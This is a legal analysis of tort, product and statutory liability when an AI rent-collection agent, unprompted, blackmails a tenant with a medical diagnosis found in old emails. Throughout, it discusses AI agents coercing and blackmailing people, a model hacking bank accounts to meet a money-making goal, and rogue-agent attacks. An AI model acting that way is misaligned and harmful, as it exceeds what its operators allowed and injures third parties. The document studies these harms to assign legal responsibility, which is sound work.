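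A developer can also test well, find a problem and release the model anyway. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives an example that resembles the tenant's case. A user tells a model to make money, and it hacks into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the developer intended or predicted. The paper suggests that the developer may be liable if it failed to take reasonable precautions against this kind of malfunction.

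Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favors strict liability, doubts that negligence law can handle such a case. Weil argues that if nobody knows how to predict or prevent a behavior, a court cannot name a precaution the laboratory should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be the careless act. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), a diet-drug case, Pennsylvania's highest court held that a company breaches its duty of care if it markets a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defense that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's dangerous conduct. Such a defense could expose the laboratory to punitive damages, because it would be admitting that it released something it could not control.

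This reply works better for a very dangerous model than for one that occasionally makes threats. A model that helps millions of people and threatens a few tenants is not too harmful for anyone to use. *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), an English case that Ramakrishnan also cites, has the same limitation. Lord Reid wrote that people should not play cricket on a ground where they cannot avoid creating a substantial risk. But the cricket club won because balls left the ground so rarely that the risk to the woman who was hit had been very small. The tenant would do better to argue that the laboratory should have released the model with stronger safeguards.

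Those safeguards might include training against coercion, a filter on outgoing messages or a rule that keeps the model out of certain kinds of work. Anthropic has greatly reduced blackmail in its own tests through training, so a laboratory that knew of similar methods and tried none of them would need to explain why. The same evidence could support a claim that the model was defectively designed.

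The laboratory's duties after release depend on how it released the model. If customers use the model through the laboratory's own servers, it can look for signs of coercion, correct the model and cut off a customer. Suppose the laboratory receives 40 complaints about threats from rent-collection agents and changes nothing for six months. A tenant threatened in the seventh month has a much better case than the first victim. She can argue that the laboratory should have retrained the model or suspended its use for debt collection, and need not argue that it should have withdrawn the model entirely.

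A laboratory that publishes its model's weights, the numbers that determine the model's behavior, gives up most of this control. Anyone can download a copy and remove its safeguards, and the laboratory cannot recall it. The tenant would then have to show that the laboratory was careless in training the model, testing it or deciding to publish it. Geistfeld likewise assigns monitoring to whoever can do it, which may be the deployer if the laboratory only builds the model.

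### What other laboratories do

Evidence of common practice would help a jury judge these choices. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts generally treat a failure to follow an industry's safety standards and customs as strong evidence of negligence. If most large laboratories test for blackmail during long tasks and this one did not, the tenant has a good argument for negligence.

The laboratory can also defend itself by showing that it followed industry custom, but that defense can fail. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey. Radio receivers would have let the crews hear a warning, but few tug owners supplied them. Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable anyway, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible device and that courts have the final say on what care requires. A laboratory therefore cannot escape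 liability merely by showing that its rivals also skipped a cheap and effective test.

Industry custom is hard to use as a measure of reasonable care here because only a few companies train the leading models and their methods change quickly. Calo told Axios that norms for reasonable AI safety practice are still emerging, which makes negligence harder to prove. Geistfeld expects disclosure laws in California and New York to help, because they require large developers to publish their safety measures. A court could then compare developers without relying entirely on documents disclosed during a lawsuit.

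Some scholars, including Bryan Choi and Chinmayi Sharma, have suggested holding AI developers to a professional standard modeled on medical malpractice. Courts usually judge doctors by what other competent doctors do, so this could make custom far more important. That would help victims if the profession had demanding standards, but while those standards are still forming, it might mostly protect developers.

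### Putting numbers on reasonable care

The *Carroll Towing* formula, which is also Judge Hand's, compares the cost of a precaution with the whole expected loss. But few precautions prevent every accident, so the better comparison is with the part of the loss that the precaution would prevent:

B < N × r × L × e

B is the yearly cost of the precaution, N the number of sessions a year, r the rate of coercive acts per session, L the harm from each act and e the share of acts that the precaution prevents.

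Suppose, with invented figures, that agents built on the laboratory's model run 10 million sessions a year, that one session in 100,000 includes a coercive act, and that each act does $50,000 of harm. That makes 100 acts and $5 million of expected harm a year. Better training and an output filter would cost $2 million a year and prevent 90% of the acts, or $4.5 million of harm. Because these precautions would prevent more than twice their cost in harm, leaving them out is careless.

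The result depends heavily on the rate:

| Rate of coercive acts | Acts a year | Expected harm | Harm prevented | Careless to omit a $2 million precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 sessions | 100 | $5 million | $4.5 million | Yes |
| 1 in 225,000 sessions | About 44 | About $2.2 million | $2 million | Break-even point |
| 1 in 1 million sessions | 10 | $500,000 | $450,000 | No |

At the lowest rate, ten people a year still receive a threat, and each suffers as much as any victim at the highest rate. The laboratory's decision is nevertheless reasonable under the formula. It would be unreasonable only if each act did more than about $222,000 of harm or someone found a cheaper precaution.

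The formula also helps explain why the tenant might sue the laboratory before the firm that built the agent. A software firm with 1% of the sessions would expect one coercive act a year, so the same precaution would save it only $45,000. A court would not expect that firm to spend $2 million on retraining a model, even if it could. The cost is reasonable only for a company that can spread it over every user.

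In practice the laboratory may not know the rate. If it believes, on reasonable evidence, that 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1 million are equally likely, the average saving is about $2.5 million, so it should still take the precaution. This holds as long as there is at least a 38% chance that the rate is 1 in 100,000.

A laboratory that has never studied the rate of coercion is in a weaker position than one that studied it and found little. Suppose a $200,000 study would settle which of the two rates is correct. There is an even chance that it would reveal the higher rate, in which case the precaution would save $2.5 million more than it costs. The study is therefore worth about $1.25 million on average to a laboratory that would otherwise do nothing, and skipping it is itself careless. The study would have to be large, however, because by the 3/*n* rule of thumb the laboratory would need about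 675,000 realistic sessions without a coercive act to show that the rate was below the break-even point.

The laboratory could dispute the other figures too. A filter that stops threats will also stop some legitimate messages. If it wrongly blocked one session in 1,000 and each blocked session cost the user $300, it would add $3 million to the burden, bringing the total to $5 million, more than the $4.5 million of harm prevented. The laboratory could also object to counting $50,000 for each victim if most of that sum is distress or lost income, which negligence law often does not compensate. The tenant's lawyer would answer that a reasonable person tries not to cause such harm, whether or not a court would award damages for it.

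A jury might never see this arithmetic. California's standard instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, tells jurors to decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. The formula is more useful to expert witnesses and to lawyers negotiating a settlement. Jurors who learn that a company knew its model blackmailed people may not care much whether the rate was above one in 225,000.

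### Strangers, and harm without injury

The laboratory's first defense would be that it owed the tenant no duty. It never dealt with her, and judges sometimes protect ordinary business from liability even for foreseeable harm. Car dealers, for example, need not check that their customers have valid licenses. In *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), California's highest court held that employers owe no duty to prevent workers from carrying Covid-19 home to their families. The infections were foreseeable, but the judges worried about how so much liability would affect businesses and the community.

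The car-dealer rule concerns someone else's bad conduct. Nobody misused the rent-collection agent, so the tenant can argue that her complaint is about the laboratory's own work. Courts have also found duties to strangers in extreme cases. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), Florida's highest court recognized that those who hold anthrax have a duty to guard it against a thief who might use it to kill. *Kuciemba* is harder for her, because a judge could have the same worry about opening every laboratory to suits from anyone who ever received a message from an agent. Ramakrishnan proposes limiting the duty to conduct that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it, which would reduce that worry.

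The proposal would also answer the objection that the tenant has suffered no bodily injury or property damage, but only if a court adopts it. Ramakrishnan also proposes extending the duty to economic and emotional harm when a model violates consumers' or third parties' clear expectations of safety. A tenant surely expects that her landlord's software won't blackmail her. But both proposals would be new law, and a trial judge might prefer to leave them to a higher court or the legislature. Under existing law, the lack of bodily injury or property damage remains the laboratory's best defense.

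### Models with no fixed purpose

The laboratory would also say that it sold a general tool and did not choose to use it to collect rent. The AI researcher Andrew Ng has gone further, arguing that liability should attach only to specific applications, not to the underlying model.

Ramakrishnan thinks it indefensible to excuse developers from all responsibility for what others do with their models, but accepts a narrower excuse. Suppose a university carelessly retrains a developer's sound model to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient receives the wrong diagnosis. The university should pay, and the developer should pay only if it had reason to expect careless work. A developer cannot foresee every use or modification of a general model, and insurers would struggle to price the risk. California's highest court took a similar view of component parts in *O'Neil v. Crane* (2012), refusing to hold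 a valve maker and a pump maker liable for asbestos in other companies' products.

The property manager's case differs from the university's if the model already tended to threaten people. A laboratory can foresee that customers will give its model goals that depend on other people's cooperation, and that those people will sometimes refuse, even if it does not foresee rent collection in particular. Geistfeld argues more generally that a developer's duties follow the broad patterns of risk it can foresee, even if it cannot tell how those risks will arise in a particular case.

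To help establish where the tendency came from, an expert could run the same rent-collection agent, with the same instructions and files, on several models. If only one of them threatens tenants, the tendency probably came from that model. If they all do, the more likely cause is how the software firm or the manager set up the agent, though every laboratory might have neglected the same problem. The British hacking exercises, in which models behaved very differently from similar starting points, suggest that such comparisons can be informative.

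### Which omission caused the threat

The tenant must prove both that the laboratory was careless and that its carelessness caused the threat. Weil considers the second requirement a serious weakness of negligence. Even if the laboratory skipped a test that any careful company would have run, the test might have found nothing, or the laboratory might have released the model anyway. Nobody can trace the threat through the model's billions of numbers to the missing test.

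A plaintiff can sometimes use statistics to prove causation. In the worked example, the omitted precaution would have prevented 90% of coercive acts. Unless the tenant's case differs in some relevant way, the precaution would probably have prevented the threat to her. That is normally enough in a civil case, where a plaintiff has to show only that her account is more likely than not to be true.

The difficulty is greater with a less effective precaution. If a precaution cost $2 million and stopped 45% of the acts, it would prevent $2.25 million in harm, so leaving it out would still be careless. Yet no victim could show that it would probably have saved her, and under the ordinary rule the laboratory would pay nobody. If the laboratory carelessly omitted three independent safeguards that would each have stopped 45% of the acts, the tenant could argue that the court should consider them together,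 because combined they would have stopped about 83%.

Ramakrishnan shows that courts have often relaxed the rule when it would defeat a whole class of deserving claims. In cases about missing warnings, many courts presume that the victim would have heeded a proper warning. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a ship's captain did not turn back to search for a sailor who had fallen overboard hours earlier. Nobody could prove that a search would have found the man alive, but a federal appeals court required the shipowner to pay full damages. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a woman died of a rare lung disease after doctors prescribed twice the maximum dose of a drug. Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that when conduct is careless because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a court may infer that the carelessness caused it.

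The victims in *Gardner* and *Zuchowicz* died, and a court might be less generous to someone who received a frightening email. Geistfeld told Consumer Finance Monitor that causation will probably be among the hardest and most contentious questions about AI. If plaintiffs can never prove causation, the duty of care has no practical effect. But Geistfeld does not think the difficulty should excuse them from proving it.

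Ramakrishnan would make the careless act easier to prove as well, through a "behavioral malfunction doctrine". Courts already let jurors infer carelessness from some accidents that rarely happen without it, such as a barrel falling from a warehouse window. Under the proposed doctrine, an agent's threat that would be a crime if a person made it could be enough to take the case to a jury, without expert testimony about training. A stronger version would require the laboratory to prove that it had been careful. For agents that deal with people online, Geistfeld similarly suggests comparing the agent's conduct with that of a reasonable person, without examining its inner workings.

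This inference becomes less reliable as more laboratories take care. In a hypothetical case, two laboratories each run 10 million sessions, and only one has taken the $2 million precaution. The careless laboratory's model commits 100 coercive acts and the careful one's commits 10, so a jury that infers carelessness from a coercive act will be right about 91% of the time. If there are 20 such laboratories and 19 are careful, the careful ones account for 190 acts and the careless one for 100, so the inference is right only about 34% of the time. The doctrine would therefore be most accurate while few laboratories are careful, and courts might need to demand more evidence as good practice spreads.

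### The American Law Institute's project

The American Law Institute's *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* may eventually guide courts on many of these questions. The institute's council approved the project in October 2024. Geistfeld and Ramakrishnan are its reporters, the scholars who draft the text, so their agreement with it is not independent support. Their advisers include judges, professors and practicing lawyers, as well as employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI.

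The institute chose a set of principles because courts have decided too few AI cases for a Restatement. The drafters apply existing tort law to AI, and no court has to follow the result. Geistfeld told Consumer Finance Monitor in May 2026 that the first part would focus on companies that supply AI commercially, with duties that depend on what each company in the supply chain can control. The liability of users will come later. The advisers had responded coolly to the first attempt to separate products from services, and the reporters had rewritten it.

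The American Law Institute's project is still at an early stage, with an advisers' meeting on a preliminary draft scheduled for October 30, 2026. The council and members must both approve any text before it becomes the institute's position, and Geistfeld expects the project to take at least a decade. Courts may cite drafts sooner, though for now only members and participants can read them.

Even a finished version of the principles might not help the tenant. According to The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, the project covers bodily injury and property damage. It leaves defamation and privacy to separate projects, and the institute will consider later whether to cover more kinds of harm. The principles could apply to the tenant's claim against the laboratory if the threat made her physically ill, but they would not apply if she lost only sleep and a job.

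## The case for treating the agent as a defective product

The tenant could also bring a product liability claim over the design of the rent-collection agent, which was able to read years of tenants' private email, write to anyone and send a threat without any check. She could sue as a bystander. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), a case about a car that veered across the road and hit another, California's highest court held that bystanders deserve at least as much protection as buyers, because buyers, unlike bystanders, can inspect a product or choose a different one.

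Like negligence, American product liability mostly compensates bodily injury and property damage, so the claim is most useful to the tenant if the threat made her ill. She must also persuade a court that the agent is a product.

### Whether software is a product

Courts developed product liability for physical goods. The American Law Institute's 1998 Restatement on the subject defines a product as tangible personal property that a business distributes for use or consumption. Intangible items such as electricity also count if people buy and use them in much the same way as physical goods. The software firm would call its agent a service because the manager pays monthly for access and the program runs on remote computers.

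Courts have also refused to treat ideas and words as products. Federal appeals judges rejected such claims in 1990, after a family blamed Dungeons & Dragons books for a suicide, and in 2002, after families blamed violent video games for a school shooting.

The leading decision on AI is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, became absorbed in it and killed himself. Judge Anne Conway, of the federal trial court in Orlando, distinguished the content Garcia complained about, which was the characters' remarks to Setzer about sex and suicide, from the app's design. Garcia alleged that the design was defective because the app did not check ages, gave users no way to report problems or exclude indecent material, and made its characters imitate human mannerisms. Conway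 let the product claims proceed so far as they arose from the design, reasoning that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged defects. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, describes the decision as applying to AI the same focus on how a feature works that courts had already adopted for social media.

Conway was deciding only whether the case could continue, so she assumed Garcia's allegations were true. Her ruling does not bind other courts, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any appeal. A post on Eric Goldman's blog, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, raises the possibility that early wins like this one give plaintiffs "false hope".

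The main court decisions of 2026 left open whether a chatbot is a product. In February, a California Superior Court judge grouped a set of suits against OpenAI as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The twelve suits allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and encouraged suicide, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Despite the title, grouping cases does not decide whether ChatGPT is a product. In March, a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for addictive features, but SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* notes that the verdict was for negligence and that courts remain undecided about product claims. In April, a federal judge let another ChatGPT case go ahead. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that the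 ruling concerned the overlap with similar cases in state court. By October, OpenAI was asking a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over a 2025 university shooting, partly on the ground that ChatGPT cannot be a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

If other courts follow *Garcia*, the software firm will argue that the tenant's complaint is about content, because a threat consists of words. She has a good answer, because the alleged harm in the cases about books and games came from a reader or player absorbing an idea. Here, the agent searched an old mailbox, picked out a diagnosis, matched it with her employer's name and used both to get money from her, without persuading her of anything. Its access to that mailbox and its freedom to send messages unchecked are features of the design, whatever any particular message contains.

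### Florida's claims against OpenAI

A suit Florida filed on June 1, 2026 shows how a plaintiff might set out these claims. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names several OpenAI companies and their chief executive, Sam Altman, as defendants. Two of its ten counts are for strict product liability, and the state would have to prove the allegations in them.

In the first of these counts, the state alleges that ChatGPT's design is defective on three grounds. It says ordinary users would not expect a chatbot to volunteer suggestions about self-harm or violence, or to cause addiction and mental decline in teenagers. It also says that the design's dangers outweigh its benefits, and that OpenAI could have reduced those dangers with a different design. In the other count, the state alleges that OpenAI never warned users of these risks.

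The allegations about a different design are the least developed. The state proposes offering a chatbot "without the harm-causing features," doing more of the safety testing that OpenAI's own scientists recommended, and keeping the safety research teams that it says OpenAI dissolved. Testing and staffing are company conduct, so they matter more to negligence than to a design defect. A chatbot without the harmful features is hardly a design, because it gives an engineer nothing to build. The tenant's lawyer would need to propose a more specific design.

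More rulings may follow, since eight other state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). But most of these cases are about harm to a chatbot's own users, and the tenant never used the rent-collection agent.

### What a safer agent would look like

States use two main tests for a defective design. Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in a foreseeable way. A property manager would expect a rent-collection agent to be persistent, and perhaps annoying, but not to blackmail anyone.

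The laboratory would argue that ordinary people have no real expectations about something as complicated as a language model. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), California's highest court limited the expectations test to cases where everyday experience is enough to judge a product's safety. The court said these can include cases about complex products, since anyone knows that a car should not explode while idling at a stoplight. It is arguably just as obvious that a rent reminder should not contain blackmail. Florida's highest court is more generous to plaintiffs and reaffirmed the expectations test in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015).

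The risk-utility test compares a product's dangers with its benefits. The 1998 Restatement requires the plaintiff to prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. In California, under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the plaintiff only has to show that the design caused her injury. The manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

The tenant could propose three alternative designs: the software firm could have restricted the agent to payment records, filtered its outgoing messages or required a person to approve each one. Suppose again that the agent sends 100,000 messages a year and that ten contain threats, each doing $20,000 of harm. In the table, which uses invented figures, these designs stop 60%, 80% and 95% of the threats, respectively.

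| Safeguard | Yearly cost | Harm prevented if used alone | Harm prevented if added to those above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to payment records only | $10,000 | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| Filter on outgoing messages | $50,000 | $160,000 | $64,000 |
| Human approval of every message | $100,000 | $190,000 | $15,200 |

If the firm used none of these safeguards, any of them would be a reasonable alternative design, because each prevents more harm than it costs. With the first two in place, the expected harm falls from $200,000 a year to $16,000, so human approval would no longer be worth its $100,000 cost. If an agent with those two safeguards still threatened a tenant, she would probably lose under the risk-utility test, although her injury would be the same as if the firm had used none.

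The tenant must also show that the alternative would have protected her in particular. Restricting access is her best choice, because the agent could not have used a diagnosis it had never seen. The firm might reply that the agent would have found another threat to make.

### Whether better training proves a safer design

Limiting the agent's access and requiring human approval are mostly the software firm's responsibility. To win a design claim against the laboratory, the tenant probably needs to show that the laboratory could have trained a safer model. She could cite "Teaching Claude Why", in which Anthropic describes training that greatly reduced blackmail in its tests. The paper is good evidence that a safer design is possible, but it does not prove her claim.

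Timing is one problem, because plaintiffs usually have to show that an alternative design was feasible when the defendant sold the product. Anthropic published its methods in May 2026. A laboratory that released its model in 2025 could say it did not know of them, though the tenant might answer that the laboratory could have developed something similar. A laboratory that released its model in autumn 2026 would have a much weaker excuse. Whether a jury may hear about improvements the defendant itself made later is a separate question of evidence.

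It is also unclear how well the training works outside the tests, given what Claude Mythos 5 later did to a maintainer. For example, training that stops an agent from blackmailing someone over an affair might not stop it from threatening someone over unpaid rent.

The best evidence would come from an expert who retrained the laboratory's model with the newer method, ran the old and new versions in the same rent-collection agent, and counted the threats from each. The expert would also need to check that the retrained model still collected rent about as well, because a model that refuses all debt collection is not a reasonable substitute. This would be expensive, and the laboratory would have to give the expert access to its model.

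### Warning the manager about a danger to the tenant

A product can also be defective because the seller did not warn about a risk it knew or should have known about. The software firm could have told the manager that the agent might use private information to pressure tenants, and advised against giving it access to old correspondence. The tenant can base a claim on the missing warning even though it would not have been addressed to her. She has to show that the manager would have followed it and that this would have prevented the threat. This would be hard to prove if the manager had ignored every other safety notice from the firm. Conway noted in *Garcia* that a buyer's failure to read a warning can defeat such a claim, but did not require the plaintiff to allege at the outset that she usually followed warnings.

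If the firm did give the manager a clear warning, the tenant's claim for failure to warn would probably fail, but her design claim should survive. A warning works best when the person who reads it is the person in danger, but the tenant could not read this one and had no say in whether the manager used the agent. The manager could have protected her but had little reason to, since the manager would receive the rent and she would suffer the harm. The Restatement says that a warning should not excuse a seller who could reasonably have removed the danger by changing the design. That principle is especially important when the victim is a stranger.

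The laboratory might argue that it warned the software firm and relied on the firm to warn landlords. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), an asbestos case, California's highest court accepted this kind of defense in principle if the buyer is knowledgeable and the supplier reasonably relies on the buyer to pass on the warning. A laboratory would find it harder to show reasonable reliance if its warning was one paragraph in a system card of several hundred pages.

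Many states also require a seller to warn customers about dangers that it discovers after the sale. Under the Restatement, this duty depends on how serious the risk is, whether the seller can identify and reach the people who need the warning, whether they are likely to know already, and how much the warning would cost. These conditions are much easier to meet for subscription software than for a ten-year-old car. The software firm bills every landlord each month and could put a notice on their screens within hours. If one landlord reports a threat, the firm tells none of the others, and the agent threatens another landlord's tenant two weeks later, that tenant would have a strong argument that the firm should have warned the other landlords. American courts are less willing to require a seller to recall or repair a product, even if the seller can change it remotely, as this firm can.

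### The laboratory as a component maker

The laboratory's main defense to a product claim would be that it supplied only a component. A similar question arose in *Garcia*, because Garcia also sued Google, alleging that Character.AI's underlying model had originated there. Conway explained that Florida law allows a claim against a component maker if the component itself was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker took a substantial part in building it into the final product in a way that made that product defective. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology and specialized computing services, and Conway found that sufficient for the claim to continue. An allegation that the app used technology similar to what Google had published would not have been enough.

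The tenant could argue that the laboratory's model was itself defective if it tended to threaten people when used in many different agents. If the danger arose only in the rent-collection agent, she would need to show that the laboratory helped to build that agent. Selling the same access to thousands of businesses probably does not count as helping to build it. She would have a better case if the laboratory's engineers had helped the software firm write the agent's instructions and choose its tools.

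The laboratory might also blame somebody else's later changes to the model. This defense would be weak if the software firm had only written instructions for rent collection, because instructions do not alter the model and the laboratory sells access for that kind of use. It would be more convincing if the firm had trained the model further on aggressive collection letters and weakened its resistance to making threats. However, the laboratory itself can often replace the model inside an agent that customers are already using. If the agent behaved well in March, the laboratory replaced its model in April, and the threats began in May, the laboratory could hardly blame somebody else's modification.

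### The new European directive

European Union legislation defines software as a product. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), numbered 2024/2853, applies to products that businesses place on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. It covers software that customers install or use over the internet, and it treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. A property manager who built an agent for the office's own use could also count as a manufacturer, but one who only subscribes to an agent would not. Free open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is still liable for defects in that software.

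A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect. Under the directive's preamble, which guides courts in applying it, a manufacturer that designs a product with the ability to develop unexpected behavior remains liable for the harm this behavior causes. This covers spontaneous coercion quite directly. Manufacturers cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect, so a warning to the manager would not be enough to make an unsafe agent safe. But the fact that a better product arrives later does not by itself prove that an older one was defective, so improved training methods would be useful but incomplete evidence in Europe as well.

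The tenant can sue both the software firm and the laboratory if the laboratory's model was defective. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control becomes liable as a manufacturer. The original manufacturer remains responsible for updates within its control. A substantially updated product also counts as newly supplied, so the new rules could apply to an agent sold in November 2026 after a substantial update.

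Proving a defect should be easier than in the United States. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and even to compile new documents, while protecting its trade secrets. The tenant might ask for earlier complaints and a record of every file the agent opened before it wrote to her. The court would presume that the agent was defective if the company refused to obey the order, if the agent lacked a legally required system for recording its operations, or if the malfunction was obvious.

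The directive also helps the tenant when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. She then has to show only that the agent was likely defective, or that the defect likely caused her injury, and the court presumes the rest. She does not have to explain how the model works. The company can still challenge these presumptions with evidence.

A manufacturer has a defense if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. The company's own knowledge is irrelevant. The relevant period lasts as long as the product is within the manufacturer's control, which may be years for a model that the laboratory keeps updating. Since researchers had published experiments on blackmail by mid-2025, a laboratory would struggle to use this defense against a claim over a similar threat. The defense might be more likely to succeed if the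 agent had used a kind of pressure that nobody had studied. Member states can withdraw the defense for certain types of product.

### Which harms the directive leaves out

The directive is much narrower on the kinds of harm that coercion usually causes. It covers death, personal injury, damage to property and the loss of data that the victim does not use professionally. Psychological harm counts as personal injury only if a doctor could recognize and certify it and it affects the victim's general health, so fear, shame and a few sleepless nights do not qualify. Pure economic loss and invasions of privacy do not by themselves create liability under the directive, although the tenant may have claims for them under data protection law or national tort law.

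These rules can lead to odd results. If the threat caused diagnosed depression that left the tenant too ill to work, she could claim the cost of therapy and her lost wages. If she stayed well but her employer dismissed her after the agent's email, she could not claim her lost wages under the directive, because the loss would not result from an injury. She also could not recover rent she paid because of the threat.

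The tenant's claim also depends on whether her country has adopted the rules. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to write the directive into national law, and they may not make its protections stronger or weaker unless it allows this. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that about a third had published draft bills by June, and Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* describes uneven progress. Some countries will probably be late. In those countries, she generally could not use the directive directly against a private company, though judges would have to interpret existing national law in line with it as far as possible.

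The law differs within the United Kingdom. Northern Ireland must implement the directive by the same date, as CMS's *Transposition Time* explains. Great Britain keeps the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which implemented the EU's older directive and defines a product as goods or electricity. An agent running on a remote server does not clearly fit that definition. A tenant in Belfast could therefore have a product claim that a tenant in Liverpool lacks. The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, began reviewing the 1987 act in 2025.

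### The proposed AI LEAD Act

A bill in the US Congress would do more for the tenant than the European directive. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* on September 29, 2025. It would let individuals sue in federal court over harm from AI systems. The bill classifies these systems as products, according to the sponsors' announcement, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*.

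The bill defines a system's design to include "unexpected skills or behaviors" that appear in it, so a laboratory could no longer argue that an unplanned threat was not part of the design. The bill also defines harm unusually broadly, to include financial and reputational injury, emotional distress, and a "distortion of a person's behavior" that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. Paying a blackmailer seems to fit that last description well.

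The table compares the harms the tenant might suffer. A "yes" means only that the law covers that type of harm, and she would still have to prove the rest of her claim.

| What happens to the tenant | Typical US product claim today | EU directive | AI LEAD Act, if enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear and shame without a diagnosis | No | No | Yes |
| Diagnosed depression | Uncertain | Yes | Yes |
| Payment of rent she already owed | No | No | Uncertain |
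| Dismissal after the agent writes to her employer | No | No | Yes |

The tenant could win a claim for careless design under the bill only by proving that a reasonable alternative existed, unless the design was manifestly unreasonable. A court could infer a defect if the incident was of a kind that defects ordinarily cause and nothing else fully explained it. The bill also imposes strict liability if a system is in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous", however careful the developer was.

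The laboratory and the software firm would both probably count as developers under the bill, since one produces the model and the other designs and codes the agent. The manager would be a "deployer", which under the bill includes anyone who uses a system for business. Deployers are liable as developers if they intentionally misuse a system or substantially modify it. A substantial modification is a deliberate change to the system's purpose or function that the developer neither authorized nor reasonably expected. Telling a rent-collection agent to collect rent is neither misuse nor modification. A court would normally have to dismiss the manager from the case on request if a developer was before the court and able to pay.

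The bill has made little progress. PolicySoup's tracking page, *AI LEAD Act*, lists it as still in the Senate Judiciary Committee, although PolicyRisk shows that more senators signed on as sponsors in March 2026. Around the start of October, several senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for companies that make or use advanced AI, partly in response to attacks by rogue agents, as Law360 reports in *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. But the bill will lapse if the current Congress does not pass it before ending on January 3, 2027. Durbin is retiring from the Senate at the same time, so Hawley or another supporter would then have to reintroduce it.

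## The case for holding the deployer or operator liable

The AI LEAD Act would often let the property manager out of the case. The argument for suing the manager starts with its gains from the agent. It saved a rent collector's wages by using software instead, and it would have received whatever money the threat brought in. The tenant can fairly ask why she should sue a laboratory she has never heard of while the business that used the agent to collect her rent pays nothing. In *The Phantom Agent*, the legal scholars Gervais and Nay argue similarly that a business that delegates wide discretion to an agent takes the risk of how the agent uses it, and that the business often understands the agent's abilities and limits better than the people the agent deals with.

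The tenant could base a claim on this in two ways. She could show that the manager or the software firm was careless in deploying the agent. Or she could ask the court to impose vicarious liability, which makes one party pay for another's wrong because of their relationship, as when an employer pays for a wrong by an employee. She would then not need to prove that anyone in the manager's office was careless, but courts are much less certain to apply vicarious liability to software.

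### Careless choice, access and supervision

American courts hold employers liable for negligently selecting or supervising their workers. A landlord is personally at fault if he hires a collector with a history of threatening debtors, hands him tenants' medical letters and never checks the collector's work. The same reasoning applies to software, because people can be careless with tools too.

A careless choice of agent is the hardest of these faults to prove. A property manager cannot test a language model the way a laboratory can, and most would rely on the software firm's description of its product. The tenant would need to point to something an ordinary buyer should have noticed, such as a warning that the agent was unsuitable for collecting debts.

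Excessive access is easier to prove. The agent needed payment records and the tenants' contact details to collect arrears, but the manager connected it to the whole office mailbox. Seeing the danger takes no knowledge of machine learning, since a careful manager would not let a temporary worker browse years of tenants' private emails either.

How much supervision is reasonable depends on its cost. Suppose the manager's agent sends 600 messages a year, checking a message before it goes out costs $1 in staff time, and a reader catches 95% of threats. As in the earlier example, an agent without safeguards makes a threat in one message in 10,000, and each threat does $20,000 of harm. The software firm can stop 92% of these threats by limiting the agent to payment records and filtering its messages. The manager could also check only the 60 messages that go to tenants who have ignored several reminders,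 which the table assumes contain 80% of the threats.

| What the manager checks | Yearly cost | Harm prevented if the agent has no safeguards | Harm prevented if the firm has added both safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 600 messages | $600 | $1,140 | $91 |
| The 60 riskiest messages | $60 | $912 | $73 |

If the agent has no safeguards, a manager who checks nothing is careless. If the software firm has added both safeguards, checking every message costs far more than it saves, but checking the riskiest tenth is still worthwhile. A court therefore needs to know what safeguards the firm had added before it can decide how closely the manager should have supervised the agent. A genuine complaint also matters, because one threat in 600 messages suggests a rate well above one in 10,000. A manager who keeps running the agent after that without checking anything has little defense.

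The software firm can make the same mistakes for every customer. If its setup screen asks for access to the full mailbox, and the agent sends messages without approval by default, many customers will run it that way. The manager was careless to grant that access, though the firm designed the setup screen that asked for it.

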